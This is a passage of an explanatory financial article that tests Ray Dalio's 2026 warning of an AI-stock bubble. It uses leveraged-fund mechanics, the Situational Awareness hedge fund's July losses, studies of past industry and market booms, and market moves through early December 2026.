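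In general, a fund that aims for L times the index's daily return has to trade L × (L − 1) × its assets × the index's return that day. For the three-times fund, that is 3 × 2 × $100 × 10%, or $60. The inverse fund also sells, because it has made money and needs a larger short position. So leveraged and inverse funds trade in the same direction rather than offsetting each other.

If the whole $200 billion were in funds that aim for twice the daily return, a 5% fall in everything they track would make them sell $20 billion that day. That is tiny next to a stock market worth about $70 trillion, but serious if most of the selling is in a few chip stocks in the last hour of trading.

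New money can offset these sales. If investors add $10 to the two-times fund after the fall, it has $90 and needs $180 of exposure, which it already has, so it sells nothing. People who buy after every fall therefore make these funds less dangerous as long as they keep buying. A lot of money was flowing into chip ETFs in July, and such buying may help explain why chip shares fell that month without collapsing.

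Buyers of the two-times fund can lose money even if the index recovers. An index that falls 10% must gain 11.1% to recover. The fund falls from $100 to $80, then gains 22.2% to reach about $97.80. But unlike the borrower in Dalio's example, a buyer can't lose more than the purchase price and never has to put up more cash.

By the end of July many of these bets were gone. A Ned Davis Research index that compares the assets of leveraged funds with those of inverse funds swung from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism in two weeks. Any figure for leveraged assets in mid-2026 therefore depends heavily on the week it was measured.

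### Situational Awareness

The clearest case of forced selling that summer was at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024 to bet on AI. Its portfolio lost 67% of its value in July, according to a letter to investors that Reuters saw and reported on 31 July (Sen and Saini, 2026). The fund sold most of its shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm, and stopped using borrowed money. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund had come "closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us".

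The fund lost about two-thirds of its value in July but was still up 80% for the year. This implies that $100 invested on 1 January had grown to about $545 by the end of June and was worth $180 a month later. An index of American chip shares fell only 11.5% in the two months to early August, so the fund must have borrowed to invest and had holdings that did much worse than the average chip share.

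Aschenbrenner likened the episode to a bank run. As prices fell, the fund struggled to stay within its risk limits, and buyers became scarce. Shares publicly associated with the fund did especially badly. Other traders could guess what it would have to sell and could profit by selling first. The damage also spread to other firms, including Jane Street, a large trading firm. It lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in about a decade, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026).

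This is very close to the mechanism Dalio described on the podcast that week, except that the trigger was a fall in chip shares rather than a wealth tax or a rise in the Fed's rate. The fall was enough because the fund had borrowed against those shares. But the chain of sales stopped. Citadel had the cash to buy the portfolio, and the S&P 500 ended the two months where it had begun. One fund's forced sales didn't burst a bubble when others still had money and wanted the shares, but that might not hold if ten such funds had to sell in the same week.

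### Forward purchases

Forward purchases scored so low in February 2021 because companies had cut their capital expenditure during the pandemic. The AI boom reversed this, and in June 2026 Alphabet alone expected to invest $180–190 billion over the year. In August, Bank of America's strategist Michael Hartnett advised clients to bet against AI companies' bonds. According to Wallstreetcn, he reasoned that capital expenditure of more than $1 trillion, combined with negative cash flow, would force the companies to sell a lot of bonds. That spending total may cover several years, so it is hard to compare with Alphabet's.

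Takeovers also count towards the measure, so SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor would have raised it. The reading could hardly have been low in mid-2026, whatever weights Bridgewater uses.

The comparison with 2000 is less alarming for high-tech production. American production of high-tech goods was 11% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, whereas it grew by about 50% a year during the dot-com boom, according to Citi (2026). But production is an imperfect guide to purchases, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, the purchase adds to its capital expenditure but not to American output.

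High spending also isn't always a forward purchase in Dalio's sense. A cloud company that rents out all its new chips within a week of installing them is meeting existing demand, but it is buying ahead if it signs a fifteen-year lease on a building that won't open until 2028. Ordinary capital expenditure figures mix the two, and they usually leave out leases that haven't started and chips ordered but not received.

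Those promises appear partly in suppliers' order backlogs, which are orders placed but not yet filled. Adding backlogs together exaggerates demand. Suppose an AI developer promises to buy $50 billion of computing from a cloud company over five years. To provide it, the cloud company orders $30 billion of chips, and the chipmaker reserves $10 billion of capacity at a factory. The three suppliers can report combined backlogs of $90 billion, but all of it depends on whether one developer can pay $50 billion.

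Customers can also cancel or renegotiate orders, depending on the contract. During a shortage they have a reason to order more than they need, because they expect to receive only part of it. If supply then improves, some of the backlog disappears just as new factories open. But real, lasting demand would also produce a long backlog, and a supplier can't tell the two cases apart from the backlog alone until payment is due. If the demand does last, the company that built early will have made the right decision.

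Fund managers seemed to think that companies were spending too much and would keep doing so. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, respondents to Bank of America's survey judged that companies were overinvesting, for the first time in two decades. By August 2026 a net 19% thought companies had borrowed too much, up from 7% in July, yet only 21% expected any of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut that year. These views are compatible if Dalio is right that a company that holds back risks losing its market to a rival.

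## Statistical tests: whether these signals predict crashes

American industries whose shares doubled in two years and far outpaced the market went on to crash about half the time. Crashes were much rarer after a whole country's market doubled. In both cases, researchers listed the booms first and then checked how each one ended, which avoids the bias of studying only famous crashes. Nobody outside Bridgewater can test Dalio's gauge this way, but academics have studied several of the signals he cites.

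### Industries that doubled

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable steep fall, and he argues that nobody has found a way to identify one. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests this claim. It divides American shares into 48 industries and finds 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an industry gained at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counts a crash if the industry then fell by 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

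Of the 40 industries, 21 (53%) crashed, compared with the usual 14% chance of a crash in a two-year period. Crashes were more likely after steeper rises.

| Minimum gain in two years, and minimum lead over the market | Cases | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Yet an investor who bought all 40 industries after they doubled would have roughly broken even over two years, because the 21 that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%. That matched the market's return, so Fama is right that a doubling alone doesn't predict returns below the market's. But it matched only because the whole market tended to do badly after these booms. Breaking even is still a poor result, since industries usually earned 21% more than cash over two years.

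The industries that crashed kept rising for an average of six months after they had doubled, gaining another 30%. Computer software qualified in March 1999, rose another 59% over eleven months, then fell by 60%. An investor who sold in March 1999 missed that rise, but two years later software shares were 36% below the sale price. Greenwood and colleagues found it virtually impossible to beat the market over one year by selling such industries, but possible over two years or more, at least for someone who already knew which warning signs would work.

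The main weakness is that the cases aren't independent. The 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, with four in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000. The researchers repeated the exercise with sectors in other countries and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 (50%) crashed. That rate seems less alarming given that the usual crash rate abroad was 24%, and many of those run-ups were part of the same worldwide booms.

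AI stocks may not meet the threshold. At their pace in the first eight months of 2026, S&P 500 technology shares would gain about 86% in two years, which is too little even before subtracting the market's rise. Chip shares rose much more, and Micron nearly doubled in May alone. The 53% figure may therefore apply to chip shares, but it doesn't apply to technology shares in general or to the S&P 500.

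### How far new shares change the odds

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for traits that separated booms that crashed from those that didn't. One was share issuance, which they measured as the percentage of an industry's companies that had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5% in the past year. It averaged 34% in the industries that crashed and 22% in the others.

The paper doesn't report crash rates for high or low issuance, but its figures allow a rough estimate. This assumes that issuance follows a bell curve among industries that crashed and another among those that didn't, with each group's reported average and spread. Ignoring issuance, the odds of a crash are 21 to 19. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had issued shares. On those curves, a figure that high is about 3.2 times as likely in an industry that will crash as in one that won't. Multiplying the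 odds by this ratio gives about 68 to 19, or a 78% chance of a crash.

| Companies that issued shares in the past year | Estimated chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 53% |
| 22% | 40% |
| 34% | 55% |
| 48% | 78% |

These estimates probably make issuance look more useful than it is, because they come from the same 40 cases they describe. When researchers test eleven traits at once, some will seem to work by luck. Issuance remained statistically significant after a lenient correction for this problem but not after a strict one, and it was a weaker sign abroad.

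The measure also gives a very different picture of 2026 than the dollar totals do, because it counts companies. SpaceX's record IPO adds one company to the count, just as a $50 million IPO would. Alphabet's offerings don't count, because they increased its share count by far less than 5%. With only 74 ordinary IPOs in the first half of the year, issuance by this measure was probably not high.

Industries that crashed had also risen faster in the second year of the boom and become more volatile, and their newer companies had outperformed the older ones. The market's CAPE averaged 25 at the start of those cases and 19 in the others. CAPE was about as high in 1999 and 2000 as in August 2026. All five run-ups from those two years ended in a crash, but they were largely parts of a single boom.

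Growing sales did not protect industries from crashing. Sales had risen 29% in a year in the industries that crashed and 23% in those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This weakens the argument that AI stocks differ from past bubbles because they are backed by real orders, though profits might have predicted crashes better than sales did.

### Whole markets that doubled

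*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) reached a less alarming conclusion from data on national stock markets. The data cover 42 markets from 1900 to 2014, according to *Market Bubbles* (2016), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They include markets that wars and revolutions wiped out. Goetzmann counted 72 cases in which a market doubled in one calendar year. Six doubled again, and only three lost at least half their value the next year: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994.

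Because bubbles can take years to deflate, Goetzmann also checked prices after five years. The table compares his results with those for industries.

| Sample | Boom | Crash | Rate after a boom | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | Doubled in two years and far outpaced the market | Fell 40% from any point within two years | 53% | 14% |
| Sectors in other countries | The same | The same | 50% | 24% |
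| National markets | Doubled in one year | Worth less than half one year later | 4% | 2% |
| National markets | Doubled in one year | Worth less than half five years later | 15% | 6% |
| National markets | Doubled within three years | Worth less than half five years later | 10% | 6% |

In all five rows, a crash was more likely after a boom. The rates differ so much partly because a country's market is more diversified than an industry, and partly because Goetzmann's definition of a crash is much harder to meet. He compares prices on two dates, so a market that doubles again and then loses 60% doesn't count, because it ends only 20% below where it started. The American crash after 2000 probably doesn't meet his definition either, since the S&P 500 fell about 49% from its highest daily close to its lowest. An investor who borrowed against shares could have lost everything in a boom that Goetzmann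 counts as ending without a crash.

Goetzmann's method suits an investor who can wait. After a market had doubled within three years, it was about twice as likely to double again over the next five years as to halve. His most extreme example is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank whose shares doubled in 1602. They didn't fall back to their earlier price until 1683, so a shareholder who sold because of the boom would have waited about 80 years to see the gain reversed.

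Neither study establishes which base rate fits 2026. The S&P 500 had at most slightly more than doubled within three years, and the American market as a whole has returned more than 100% in two years only three times since 1925. Goetzmann's rates are more relevant to whether the whole market will crash, while those of Greenwood and colleagues are more relevant to whether chip shares will.

### New shares and interest rates as predictors

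Researchers have studied issuance for longer as a predictor of the whole market. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, Baker and Wurgler measured what percentage of the money American companies raised each year from new shares and bonds came from shares. From 1927 to 1996, the average was 21%. After years when shares made up more than 27%, the market lost 6% on average over the next year. After years when they made up less than 14%, it gained 14% on average. Baker and Wurgler concluded that managers sell shares when the market is overpriced, which is also Lamont's reasoning. Subtracting buybacks made little difference to their results.

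Baker and Wurgler didn't test for crashes, and their measure can miss a boom that companies finance with debt. If share sales and bond sales both double, the proportion of share sales stays the same. In 1996 it was near the middle of its historical range, although shares were already extremely expensive by other measures. Heavy borrowing by the cloud companies would have held it down in the same way in 2026.

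A larger problem is that the pattern faded. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, retested dozens of published predictors with data up to 2020. They asked how each would have served an investor who knew only what had happened so far. Someone forecasting 1975, for instance, could use data up to 1974 but not the rest of the century. They scored each predictor with the out-of-sample R²:

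R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the past average)

A score of zero means the predictor did no better than assuming that shares would return their past average, and a negative score means it did worse. The table lists the predictors closest to the signals in Dalio's warning and gauge.

| Predictor | Related signal | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings relative to price | High prices | −1.2% |
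| Book value relative to price | High prices | −1.4% |
| Short-term interest rate | Rising rates | 0.1% |
| Long-term government bond yield | Rising rates | −0.6% |
| Net issuance | New shares | −0.5% |
| Baker and Wurgler's equity share, two versions | New shares | −15.7% and −0.3% |
| Companies' investment relative to their existing capital | Forward purchases | 2.3% |

In the first half of the data, a high equity share came before low returns, as Baker and Wurgler had found. In the second half, the relationship nearly disappeared in one version of the test and reversed in the other.

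Companies' investment relative to their existing capital has the best result in the table, though it gets little attention in coverage of Dalio's warning. When this ratio was high, shares later did worse, and this held in both halves of the data. The R² of 2.3% is a small improvement on guessing the average, and Baker and Wurgler, who measured investment differently, found almost no relationship. Still, the result gives some support to including capital expenditure in the gauge.

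Results this poor are not unusual when predictors are retested. Goyal and Welch found in the original working paper of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* that none of the predictors they tried would have helped an investor. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) extended the data to the end of 2021 in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. They found that more than a third of the 29 newer predictors no longer worked even with hindsight, and half of the rest did poorly without it.

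These failures are strong evidence against using high prices, bond yields or share sales to decide whether to own shares next year. The signals could still be useful for Dalio's purpose, because the tests look a year ahead at most, and valuation predicts returns better over ten years. The tests also use one predictor at a time and forecast the average return, which can stay the same while the risk of a crash rises, as it did for the 40 industries.

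Other research casts doubt on interest rates as a trigger. Galí and Gambetti (2015), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles*, estimated how share prices respond when a central bank tightens policy for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Their model allowed this response to change over time. They found long periods in which shares ended up higher after a tightening. In the working-paper version, they add that prices first fell briefly.

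One theory of bubbles predicts that a higher interest rate lowers the value of a company's future profits at once but makes the bubble in its share price grow faster afterwards. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $60 reflects future profits and $40 is a bubble that pays nothing. Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to grow as fast as money in a safe investment. At an interest rate of 5%, they must expect it to reach $42 after a year, and at 7%, $42.80. But Greenwood and colleagues note that recent evidence has not favoured theories of this kind.

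Galí and Gambetti report averages over periods and don't test whether tightening raises the risk of a crash. Their estimates also depend on separating the central bank's own decisions from its reactions to the economy, which is difficult. Still, their results fit the boom that followed the Fed's 1994 rate rises, and they make it hard to treat rising rates as a reliable trigger of a crash.

### What shares did after Dalio's readings

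Dalio's own readings are too few for a statistical test, but the returns that followed them are easy to check. The next table uses rounded S&P 500 levels from around the time of each reading and excludes dividends.

| Reading | S&P 500 at the time | Gain to 4 December 2026 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021: 77th percentile | 3,880 | 88% | 12% |
| January 2022: 70% of the way to the highest bubble | 4,500 | 62% | 10% |
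| May 2022: 40th percentile | 4,000 | 83% | 14% |
| March 2024: 52nd percentile | 5,100 | 43% | 14% |
| November 2025: about 80% | 6,540 | 12% | 11% |

Shares rose somewhat faster after the two low readings than after the three high ones, as they should if the gauge works. But the periods overlap and all end on the same day, so the five results are far from independent. An investor who sold at any of the high readings and never bought back in would have missed a large gain.

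The January 2022 reading came closest to a timely warning. The S&P 500 had just peaked, and by October it was about a fifth below its level at the reading. The February 2021 reading was higher but came almost a year before the peak. By May 2022 the gauge had dropped to the 40th percentile, but the index then fell about another 10%. Dalio's judgement in March 2024 that there was no bubble held up well, as the index rose 28% by November 2025.

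The gauge did better with the shares it singled out, since Dalio's basket of bubble stocks fell by about a third in the year to May 2022. However, his claim about relative returns covers three to five years, a horizon that ended between February 2024 and February 2026 for the February 2021 basket. To check the result, outsiders would need the names and weights of about 50 companies, but his essays name only a few. Of those, Tesla ended 2025 above its January 2022 price, while Roku ended the year far below its own.

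Even with the full list, a fair test would need to compare the basket with other young technology companies, because young, fast-growing companies of all kinds did badly when interest rates rose in 2022. If the basket fell no more than those other technology companies, the gauge added nothing to the simpler rule of avoiding such companies when rates are about to rise. Bridgewater could settle this by publishing the gauge's score for each share on each date, but competitors could then copy the gauge.

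### From the August warning to early December

American shares kept rising after the podcast. *Wall Street feiert noch* (2026), a German article from 7 October, described record highs alongside high valuations and growing debt. The S&P 500 was at about 7,800 that day, roughly 1% above its level at the end of August.

Dalio's warnings became more urgent. In September, according to Pringle, he linked the bubble to growing wealth inequality. On 7 October, at the conference in Singapore, he said that the bubble was close to bursting and that rising interest rates could burst it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026). The Business Index's *Ray Dalio Says the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) also mentions technology companies' mounting debt. The next day he warned that shares could come under growing pressure even though profits were still rising, according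 to *Investor warnt* (2026).

Dalio repeated that bubbles usually burst when people have to sell assets to spend their paper wealth. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio's Warning* (2026) takes this to mean households that run out of savings and sell shares to pay their bills. That reading is narrower than Dalio's account, because founders who owe tax and investors who have borrowed can run short of cash while most households are comfortable.

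"Close" was a departure for him after his earlier cautions about timing, but he still gave no date and no size for the fall.

AI stocks fell in November and had recovered only part of the loss when December began, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.4% to 7,301.65 and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) reports. That left the S&P 500 about 6% below its level on 7 October. Over the same period, the Nasdaq-100, which gives AI stocks more weight, fell about 14%, and the Dow only about 1%.

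So far this looks more like investors moving out of AI stocks than investors selling whatever they can to raise cash. On 2 December, for example, the Dow and health-care shares rose while technology shares fell.

Interest rates had risen, as Dalio warned they might. The ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), compared with 4.68% in mid-August. Traders had been almost certain the Fed would raise its rate by a quarter of a point at its 8–9 December meeting, but a weak employment report on 4 December raised some doubt.

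Higher yields probably hurt AI stocks, but we can't use daily share prices to separate that effect from the effects of other things happening at the time. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on 2 December after members of Congress said they weren't satisfied with chief executive Jensen Huang's explanations. Attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up oil prices, which raises inflation and so can raise interest rates. The economy was also strong by some measures, with more job openings in October than at any time since May 2024.

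### Why four months can't settle the matter

Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall as a crash, and the Nasdaq-100 had not come close to that by 4 December. It would have had to drop from about 31,200 on 7 October to about 18,700, and it was still near 26,850.

Four months without a crash is very weak evidence against Dalio. Suppose one investor thinks AI stocks resemble the industries that doubled and have a 53% chance of crashing within two years, while another puts the chance at the usual 14%. If a crash is equally likely in any month of those two years, the chance of one within the first four months is about 9% on the first investor's view and 2% on the second's. Someone who thought in August that the two investors were equally likely to be right should now give the first a 48% chance instead of 50%.

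A crash in those four months would have been more informative, raising that figure to about 79%. But it wouldn't have shown that Dalio was right about the cause. If AI stocks had collapsed because a new model made existing chips obsolete, owners would have suffered the losses he predicted without any prior need for cash.

Greenwood and colleagues allow two years for a crash. Counted from the podcast, that period runs to the end of July 2028. Dalio's forecast of low returns over the ten years from November 2025 can't be checked until 2035.
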